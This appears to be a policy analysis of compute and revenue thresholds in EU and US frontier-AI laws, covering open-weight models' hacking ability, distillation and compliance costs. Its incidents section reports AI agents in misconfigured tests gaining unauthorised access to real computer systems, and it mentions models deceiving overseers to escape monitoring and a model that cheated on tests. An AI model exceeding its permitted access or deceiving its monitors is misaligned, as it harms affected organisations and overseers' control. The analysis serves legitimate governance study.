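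The revenue floor probably excludes none of the five developers. It includes affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, cannot fall below it by having few customers of their own. At today's prices, almost anyone who can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations is either a very large company or a start-up with substantial sales.

This could change as computing gets cheaper. In the example of the developer with $200 million in revenue, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $140 million. Epoch projects that performance per dollar will improve about 1.3-fold a year. If rental prices followed, the same run would cost about $50 million after four years. Many more small companies could then afford one, and the floor would start to exempt them from the heavier duties.

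A similar floor in the EU would have more effect now, because the EU's lower threshold already covers smaller companies. Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Meta and Nvidia would stay covered, but Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu might not. Neither forecast predicts the number of developers. Kumar and Manning's assumptions allow for between two and 20 frontier developers, depending on how much of the world's training compute goes into the largest run.

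### Old models above the line

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold. A model's training compute never falls, so Llama 3.1 405B will stay covered unless the Commission raises the threshold or Meta rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

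Algorithms have improved by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, according to estimates that Epoch AI reports. At the slow rate, matching Llama 3.1 405B in December 2026 would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and at the fast rate about 7 × 10^23. Both are below the EU's threshold, so a developer could now train a somewhat better model than Llama 3.1 405B without entering the systemic-risk class.

The gap began to close within months. Qwen-2.5 72B came out in September 2024 and used about a fifth as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B. When Epoch estimated compute from test scores, Llama's estimate was only 1.7 to 3 times higher than Qwen's, depending on which other models Epoch used to fit the curve. Qwen still trailed Llama, but by much less than its training compute would suggest.

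Many other models above the threshold are in Llama's position. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with numerical compute estimates, 19 used less than a tenth of the compute of Grok 4, including the original GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B. Their abilities probably lag by more than the difference in compute alone would produce, since newer models also get more capability from each FLOP.

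The over-inclusion rate for these 25 models depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. The rate is 76 percent only if a model must be near the frontier. Suppose instead that a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through some step in making a weapon, and that GPT-4 could already do this. Then every model on the list that is at least as capable as GPT-4 would be dangerous, however far behind the frontier it had fallen. The rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 76 percent, or higher if even the largest of these models are harmless.

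The fact that a model lags the frontier weakens the case for covering it only if criminals can easily get a more capable model without safeguards. To a criminal, a closed model that refuses dangerous requests is no substitute for an older one whose weights anyone can download and modify.

A duty to test Llama 3.1 405B is also less useful now than it would have been in July 2024, because researchers have had more than two years to examine the model.

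### Why outsiders cannot check

These estimates rely on models from 2025 and earlier because developers of the leading closed models in 2026 do not publish their training compute. Few companies have publicly disclosed crossing 10^26, according to an article on JD Supra, a site for law-firm commentary.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a small developer's family of language models, is an example of what disclosure would involve. It calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved. The total for the larger model is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at full speed, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model is clearly below the EU's threshold.

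The share of peak speed is hard for outsiders to estimate. If *Thomson* had assumed 30 percent throughout instead of using measured values for each stage, its estimate would have been 2.2 times lower. An error of that size makes no difference for a model so far below the threshold, but it could determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. A run that an outsider estimated at 6 × 10^25 might have used 1.3 × 10^26.

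Coverage under the state laws also depends on facts that can't be found on a leaderboard, such as the compute spent on later fine-tuning and a developer's plans for a training run it has just begun. Epoch's list includes only publicly known models.

Regulators have more power than outsiders to request information from developers, but they may still have to rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of ways to verify compute using chips and data centres, finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming reported training compute or detecting undisclosed runs.

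SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify. Annual revenue is easier to verify for a listed company, but a private one may not publish it.

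New York may produce the first official count of covered developers. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers operating in the state have to register by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connection to New York. Companies assess themselves, so a developer that wrongly decides it is below the threshold will not appear on the register.

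## Dangerous systems that escape coverage

New York's register will also omit developers that have a dangerous model but correctly judge that they fall below the threshold. A compute threshold works only if the models people can train below it stay harmless, a condition set out in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

That condition can fail in several ways. Distillation, extra computation when answering, and narrow training on biological data can each produce a capable model with little training compute. A revenue floor can exempt a developer from the heavier duties even if its model is above the compute threshold, and a foreign developer may be out of a regulator's reach. The best evidence of danger concerns hacking by Chinese open-weight models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. The evidence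 on distilled and biological models is much thinner.

### Open-weight models close behind the frontier

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with older closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst could do to those requiring ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

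AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's headline gap of 4 to 7 months therefore fits V4-Pro only on the short tasks. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

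The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-run company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. A model four months behind on hacking could be years behind on biological weapons, or not behind at all.

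*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also finds that GLM-5.2's cyber ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. The best closed models were well ahead. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, gives a model 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far the model gets in turning them into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, scored 57 percent.

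Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this ability took about five months to reach an open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

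Outside results also suggest a lag, though a slightly longer one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an Epoch AI index to put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multistage attack scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none, and Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the firm planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, so scores on public code may overstate how well a model would do on software it has never seen.

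These models are cases of under-inclusion only if they are below a threshold. Both companies' models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb for training compute is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a tenth of the American states' threshold but only 3 percent below the EU's. The rule of thumb leaves out some operations, and the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so V4-Pro could be on either side of the EU's threshold.

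The training compute of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is unknown. The nearest public figures are for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series. According to recodechinaai's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhipu would have had to use about 15 times as much compute as it did for GLM-5 to reach the American threshold, which seems unlikely. It would have needed less than 1.5 times as much to reach the EU's.

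Compute is also unknown for Kimi K3, a July 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly on the same simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) | Evidence on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
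| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, first stage only | Too close to call | Below | 5 months behind on short tasks, further behind on the simulated network |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably below | 4 to 7 months behind |
| GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably below | 6 to 7 months behind; completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts |

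Of the four models, only V4-Pro has published figures that place it below the American threshold, and it is the weakest on the simulated network. The stronger models probably escape coverage in the American states too, but this is unconfirmed.

EU and California rules both apply to foreign developers. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, and its exemptions for open-source models do not extend to systemic-risk models. California's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the developer is based. But a state regulator has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the United States, and no regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Lowering the threshold would not help with either problem.

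### Ability that training compute does not capture

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on text generated by a large one. Suppose the developer with the 400-billion-parameter model uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes another 9 × 10^23. The EU counts both amounts because its definition covers synthetic data generation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, but the total is still only 4.9 × 10^24, about half the EU's threshold. The 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model would probably not count towards the small one, although the small one benefits from it. Some bills have tried to cover distilled models explicitly.

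*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating what a developer can deploy from the original training run. Confirmed cases of a dangerous distilled model are hard to find, and the nearest example is a conjecture about Kimi K3. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. If so, a distilled model may inherit general competence more readily than the hardest skills, and distillation would be a smaller gap in the law than it first seems.

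Developers can also make smaller models better without distillation. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model of V4.1-Flash, with at most 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as the base model of V4-Pro, with 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes this partly to better selection of training data. To reach the EU's threshold in its first training stage, a model of that size would need more than 100 trillion tokens, three times as many as V4-Pro had.

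A developer can also make a model more capable after the main training run. According to Zhipu's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stages that shape a finished model. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in four of 100 difficult tasks from an Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. Compute from these later stages counts towards the thresholds, but it can be small. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, although large-scale reinforcement learning can take far more. A model may therefore gain a skill useful to an attacker while its total compute barely changes.

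The laws do not count the computation that a model uses while answering. A user can let a model reason at length, have it make many attempts and keep the best, or run it in a loop with software tools for hours. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, claims that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. Ansari gives no source for this hundredfold reduction, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

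OpenAI's GPT-5 is a leading model that falls below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch puts its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure reproduced in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch argues that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor and expects OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learns to scale up post-training. But Epoch's separate estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the published figures are too rough to establish which run was larger or to rule out that one of them crossed 10^26. GPT-5 is well above the EU's threshold either way.

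Counting the compute used to generate answers would not easily fix this. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack on the simulated network. For V4-Pro, that is about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of its training compute, which is too little to push a model over the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including this compute in any measure of performance and cites a report that models use about four times as much compute for answering as for training. But a total across all users mostly measures how popular a model is, and one determined attacker would add very little to it.

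### Small and specialised models

Governor Newsom warned of the danger of small, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047. Puri, a researcher at RAND, tries to measure that danger in *Small models, big threats* (2026), using scores for more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also broke past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images into tasks, and estimated the computing power needed to repeat them with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for every case.

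This shows that the need for computing power would not stop such an attacker. Puri admits it is not fully proven that models of that size are good enough to carry out the campaigns, and developers may have tuned their models to score well on the tests. More direct evidence comes from an experiment Puri cites, in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

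Most of these harms are also outside the purposes of the American state laws, so a small model that produces convincing propaganda is a better example of under-inclusion in the EU than under those laws. Lowering a threshold to catch such models would heavily burden legitimate uses. In Puri's measurements, ordinary business and academic uses of AI, such as speech transcription and protein research, needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns did. Any limit on computing power tight enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

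Specialised biology models may escape coverage because they are too narrow to meet the legal definitions. SB 53 applies only to a "foundation model", which must have broad training data and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also requires significant generality. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences may meet neither definition, however much compute its developer used. President Biden's revoked executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but the state laws have no equivalent.

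The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a 2025 model that predicts and generates DNA, would have been above that special threshold. Training its 40 billion parameters on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA sequence took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both general thresholds. Exceeding the special threshold would not make Evo 2 dangerous. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, and there is no public evidence that the model would help someone make a weapon.

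The published evidence on biological danger is mostly about general-purpose models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that these models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence that the model's safeguards are weak but little evidence that it has dangerous knowledge.

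### Companies below the revenue floor

Zhipu also illustrates the problem with a revenue floor. CAISI reports that Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which the heavier state duties begin. If Zhipu trained a model above 10^26 operations now, it would face only the lighter duties. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would pass $500 million in 2028 and face the heavier duties from 2029, because the laws apply them based on the previous calendar year's revenue.

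Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can spend on training. Investors valued Zhipu at about $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. A company with that valuation could sell a small number of new shares to pay for a training run above 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at the prices in the earlier example.

This failure is possible but has not been observed so far. Zhipu's models are probably below the compute threshold, so the revenue floor makes no difference to its duties. Nobody has publicly identified a model trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developer had less than $500 million in revenue.

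### The incidents of 2026

Several of the year's most alarming events involved very large developers. Agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached computer systems outside their tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and later said it was planning an independent review with METR. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, and one of the models was internal to Anthropic.

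Under-inclusion is not a convincing explanation. All four companies have trained models above the EU's threshold, and each company or its corporate group has far more than $500 million in revenue. Outsiders cannot tell which of their models exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but lowering that threshold or the revenue floor would not have brought in a company that the laws had missed.

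The timing of the duties may better explain how dangerous systems escape coverage, at least in Europe. California's SB 53 covers a developer from the start of a training run, contrary to Ansari's description of existing thresholds as imposing duties once training is complete. A large developer's framework must also address catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California's duties were therefore already in force while the companies were running their tests.

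The EU Act is less clear. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and must assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Ansari cites research concluding that the Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what this means in practice. A company could argue that the Act does not cover a test of an unreleased model, though the argument would be much weaker for a model already on sale in Europe.

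The clearest failure was in what the duties required. SB 53 makes a large developer write and follow a safety framework, but the developer decides what goes into it. The law does not require a company to cut a hacking test off from the internet or to have someone else check that the test is isolated. A misconfigured test might be a violation if the company had committed to such isolation in its framework, but without that commitment the company could have complied in full.

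The incident-reporting rules are narrow too. In California, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion would probably not qualify. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but an intrusion that a company quickly contained might not meet it.

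In the formula for a threshold's cost, these incidents are evidence about h, the harm that a duty prevents, rather than about the number of dangerous models missed. The four companies would still have been free to run the same tests if the same duties had covered twice as many developers.

### Whether dangerous abilities appear at the frontier first

In response to the evidence on open-weight and distilled models, defenders of compute thresholds say that a threshold is meant to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, usually in one of the largest models. They accept that the ability will spread to smaller models later, but argue that by then developers and governments will understand it and can have defences ready. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes this argument, and AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare.

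The cyber results support the claim about order. Mythos Preview could build complete attacks months before GLM-5.3 could. Four closed models had completed AISI's simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did. Irregular had already seen GLM-5.3's progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The gap in compute spending helps explain this order. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as Zhipu and its Chinese rival Minimax combined.

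The results show that dangerous abilities reached closed models first. However, outsiders do not know how much compute went into those models, so the results do not show that they were above 10^26 operations. The estimate for GPT-5 suggests that some frontier models may fall below that level, and the EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover them.

The reply also depends on how defenders use the time. With a lag of four to seven months, a risk assessment that a developer publishes at a model's release could still help software companies decide what to fix, but a yearly audit could easily arrive after the open-weight version. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run near-frontier agents in secret while many defenders have no access to the best closed model. If so, restricting the frontier model could waste part of the lead that the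 threshold is supposed to provide.

Biology is the hardest case for the argument that dangerous abilities will appear in larger models first. A specialised model can learn to design biological sequences that no general-purpose model can, with a small fraction of the training compute. If such a model were the first to acquire a dangerous ability, there would be no earlier warning from a larger one, and neither the American nor the European threshold would require anyone to look for that ability.

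## Estimates of what compliance costs

A lower threshold, or a special one for biological models, would cover more of the systems that are now missed, but more developers would have to pay to comply. The available estimates of that cost mostly cover paperwork. For a reporting duty, they range from about $28,000 to $800,000 per company per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Testing and securing a model could cost many times more, so the total depends mainly on work that these estimates leave out.

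### The federal reporting rule

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the reporting section of President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months. Companies with very large computing clusters would also report. The bureau would then send questions about training plans, ownership of the model's weights, security and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. A company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer.

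The developer with the planned run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP would have had to report, because the rule counted reinforcement learning as training.

The bureau estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. The bureau did not break the total down by task or convert it to dollars. It expected the rule to have no significant effect on small businesses, because only well-resourced technology companies had enough computing power to be covered.

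Three trade associations objected to the quarterly schedule. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded the 333-hour estimate was too low. It said a report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, warned of significant operational burdens.

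Neither CCIA nor the Chamber offered a figure, so their comments suggest that the estimate is too low but not by how much. Both groups represent companies that would have had to file the reports, so they had a reason to emphasise the burden. But they also knew more than the bureau about how these companies work, and the Chamber's list of teams plausibly explains why the hours would add up.

The Chamber also misread 333 hours as the most that the bureau expected any company to spend. If the total is fixed, fewer companies means more hours for each, such as 1,000 hours each for five companies.

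Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, sought a better estimate by asking three language models to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the federal rule. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours for the first year, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes from this and similar exercises on California privacy rules that official figures are probably too low. For the federal rule, however, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, Grok's was slightly above it and only Claude's was much higher.

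A simulation like this is weak evidence because none of the models has prepared such a report or seen records of how long one takes. Their answers may reflect what people have written about compliance in general, including complaints about it. The three answers also differ by a factor of four, and there is no way to tell which is closest. The study that inspired Rinehart simulated 1,052 real people and checked the simulated answers against their real ones. Nobody could check Rinehart's estimates this way because the reporting rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

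Rinehart also cites a human estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, the highest for this rule. It comes from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments and is not a frontier AI developer.

### How reliable official estimates are

American agencies often have little data when they estimate the burden of paperwork. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, examined 200 such estimates, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. Only the tax authority had surveyed the people who filled in its forms. Where data were missing, the agencies relied on their own staff's judgement. In 76 of the 200 cases, they gave no dollar cost for people's time. The Commerce Department was not one of the four agencies, but it later omitted the same figure for its AI rule.

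GAO found errors in both directions. The Department of Agriculture's estimate of the cost of keeping records on where food comes from was as much as $270 million too low. A health agency overestimated the time for a different set of forms by more than 12 million hours because of two arithmetic mistakes. The Food and Drug Administration first assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to give a patient a guide to a medicine, but changed this to three minutes after a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists would have to print the guide first.

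GAO's findings are a good reason to distrust the 5,000-hour figure, but not to assume it is too low. The pharmacy case supports the trade associations in one respect, since a distributor who knew the work corrected the agency's estimate by a factor of 36. But the distributor identified the step the agency had missed. A similar comment on the AI rule might have listed the hours each team would need.

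### Reporting costs compared with a training run

The conversion to dollars depends on the hourly rate, and Rinehart's article includes two. The lower, $100.61, is a lawyer's hourly wage from an official analysis of California's privacy rules. The higher, $395, is what a front-end engineer (someone who builds the visible part of a website) charges as a contractor, according to a site that collects such rates from the public. Neither is the pay of an AI safety specialist, so the results are rough.

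| Source of the estimate | Hours per company | Hourly rate | Cost per year | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $100.61 | $28,200 | 0.03% |
| Commerce Department, 15 companies | 333 | $100.61 | $33,500 | 0.03% |
| Grok | 380 | $100.61 | $38,200 | 0.04% |
| Commerce Department, five companies | 1,000 | $100.61 | $100,600 | 0.10% |
| Claude, lower rate | 1,140 | $100.61 | $114,700 | 0.11% |
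| Claude, higher rate | 1,140 | $395 | $450,300 | 0.45% |
| Wan | not given | not given | $570,000–815,500 | 0.57–0.82% |

The lower rate is somewhat too low because it leaves out benefits such as insurance and pensions. In one example, GAO set benefits at 33 percent of wages, which would raise the Commerce Department's figure from $33,500 to about $44,600. Even the corrected figure is tiny compared with the cost of the training run.

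Reporting costs are also a small part of the formula for the cost of a misplaced threshold. In the earlier example, a low threshold covered twelve more models than a high one. If each extra model cost its developer between $33,500 and $450,300, the total would be between $402,000 and $5.4 million. To justify that cost, the reports would have to reduce the probability of a $1 billion loss by 0.04 to 0.54 percentage points. Whether they reduced it at all would depend on how officials used the information.

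All these figures cover only reporting. The rule required companies to report the results of any safety tests they had carried out, but it did not require them to run any.

### Estimates for the state laws

California's legislature estimated SB 53's cost to the state but not to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an August analysis of the bill as amended in July, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight staff and outside consultants. The next month, after amendments moved incident reports to another office, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) put that office's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. Smaller amounts would go to the Department of Technology and to enforcement.

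In New York and Illinois, large frontier developers pay a share of what the state spends on running the law, so these budget figures affect their costs. If New York spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and split the bill equally among five developers, each would pay $400,000. That is about twelve times the $33,500 implied by the Commerce Department's estimate. The formula should include this spending whether developers or taxpayers pay for it.

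*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document that a Claude user posted online, estimates developers' own compliance work at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, including 400 to 600 for writing the safety protocol, and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At the two hourly rates above, the first year would cost between $211,000 and $1.1 million. The document has the same weaknesses as Rinehart's simulation, and it seems to describe the bill before the governor and legislature agreed to weaken it.

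Even so, much of the work may recur. The official analysis of California's privacy rules assumed that later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, while the New York estimate implies about 57 percent. A higher share seems reasonable for a frontier AI law, because each new model needs a new report. Under SB 53, a large developer must also review its safety framework every year, according to the National Law Review, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

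The yearly audits in Illinois are harder to price. California's bill once included them too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that lawmakers delayed the audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, and later amendments removed them. The Illinois audits start in 2028. If there are still few qualified auditors by then, developers could pay high fees or struggle to find one. However, only a very large fee would matter much to these companies, because they all have revenue above $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost each of them less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

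### Figures that belong to other laws

Some large estimates of the cost of AI regulation concern businesses that use AI, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of a frontier AI law. Rinehart's article, for example, is mostly about California privacy rules that apply when a company handles sensitive personal information or lets software make significant decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending. The official analysis put the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $835 million. Rinehart's preferred estimate of their cost over ten years is $31 billion to $49 billion.

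The totals are high because as many as 52,326 businesses might have to comply, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations covers only a handful of developers. The official estimate for one business's risk assessment is 120 hours, or $6,768, which is much less than the Commerce Department's estimate for a frontier developer.

The German statistical office's estimates for the EU's AI Act cover high-risk AI applications, such as software for screening job applicants, and not the duties for systemic-risk models. A company can have a high-risk application without training a model.

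### What the estimates leave out

The largest omission is probably model testing. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, which takes specialists and computing power. If a developer hired ten engineers to do this full time, at 2,000 hours each and the $395 contract rate, they would cost $7.9 million a year. That is more than 17 times the highest reporting estimate at the same rate, so the dispute over whether reporting takes 333 or 1,140 hours matters little by comparison. If each of the twelve extra models in the earlier example needed such a team, the low threshold would have to reduce the probability of a $1 billion loss by 9.5 percentage points to justify the cost.

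The estimates also omit the cost of security. The federal rule would have made companies describe how they protected their models from theft, and SB 53 makes large developers publish a description of their cybersecurity practices. Writing the description costs little, but the protection itself may involve new hardware, stricter access rules and slower work for researchers. EU law requires developers to keep systemic-risk models secure, so it can make a company pay for protection it would otherwise have gone without.

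Compliance can also delay a release. The developer in the example would have $150 million tied up in computing costs. If its capital costs 10 percent a year, a one-month delay costs it $1.25 million, before counting lost sales or the loss to users. The American state laws shouldn't cause long delays, since none makes a developer wait for official approval. The law firm alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that New York's transparency report is due before or at the time of release, so a company that prepares it during training may lose no time. The EU's duties are more likely to cause delay, because a test can reveal a problem that takes months to fix.

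Developers also face legal exposure. When SB 53 was before the legislature, CCIA and two other business groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million penalty, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million. If a developer thinks it has a 5 percent chance of paying one $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $50,000, which is more than the Commerce Department's estimate for all the paperwork. Although a company should budget for this, a legislature should leave it out of the formula because the state receives what the developer pays. The cost to society is what both sides spend on lawyers and what developers give up by being too cautious.

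The last omission is the overlap between laws. A developer that sells in California, New York, Illinois and Europe has to follow four sets of rules, but adding up four separate estimates would count much of the work several times. The three state laws ask large developers for similar safety frameworks. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* advises companies to plan for California's law and the EU Act together because the two are so similar. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's alert, adds that New York, like California, has a way for developers to rely on federal incident reports if they send the state copies at the same time.

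The remaining differences between state laws still add compliance costs, which grow with the number of laws even when the laws are nearly identical. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but New York and Illinois give only 72 hours, so in practice the developer has to be ready to meet the shorter deadline everywhere. Lawyers also have to check whether each state's definitions cover the same event.

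### Total cost and added cost

Developers would do some of this work without a law. The total cost of compliance is everything a company spends on activities the law requires, while the added cost is only what it would not have spent otherwise. Only the added cost belongs in c. If a developer already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and a new law raises that to $21 million, the total cost is $21 million and the added cost is $1 million.

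Similarly, under US guidance on paperwork estimates, agencies should leave out the hours that businesses spend on their customary practices, GAO explains. The Commerce Department's 5,000-hour estimate should therefore already exclude work that companies did for their own purposes, such as keeping track of their computing clusters. But agencies do not always apply the guidance consistently. Transportation officials told GAO that they had left out some costs because the work was part of normal business, even though they had counted the hours for that work.

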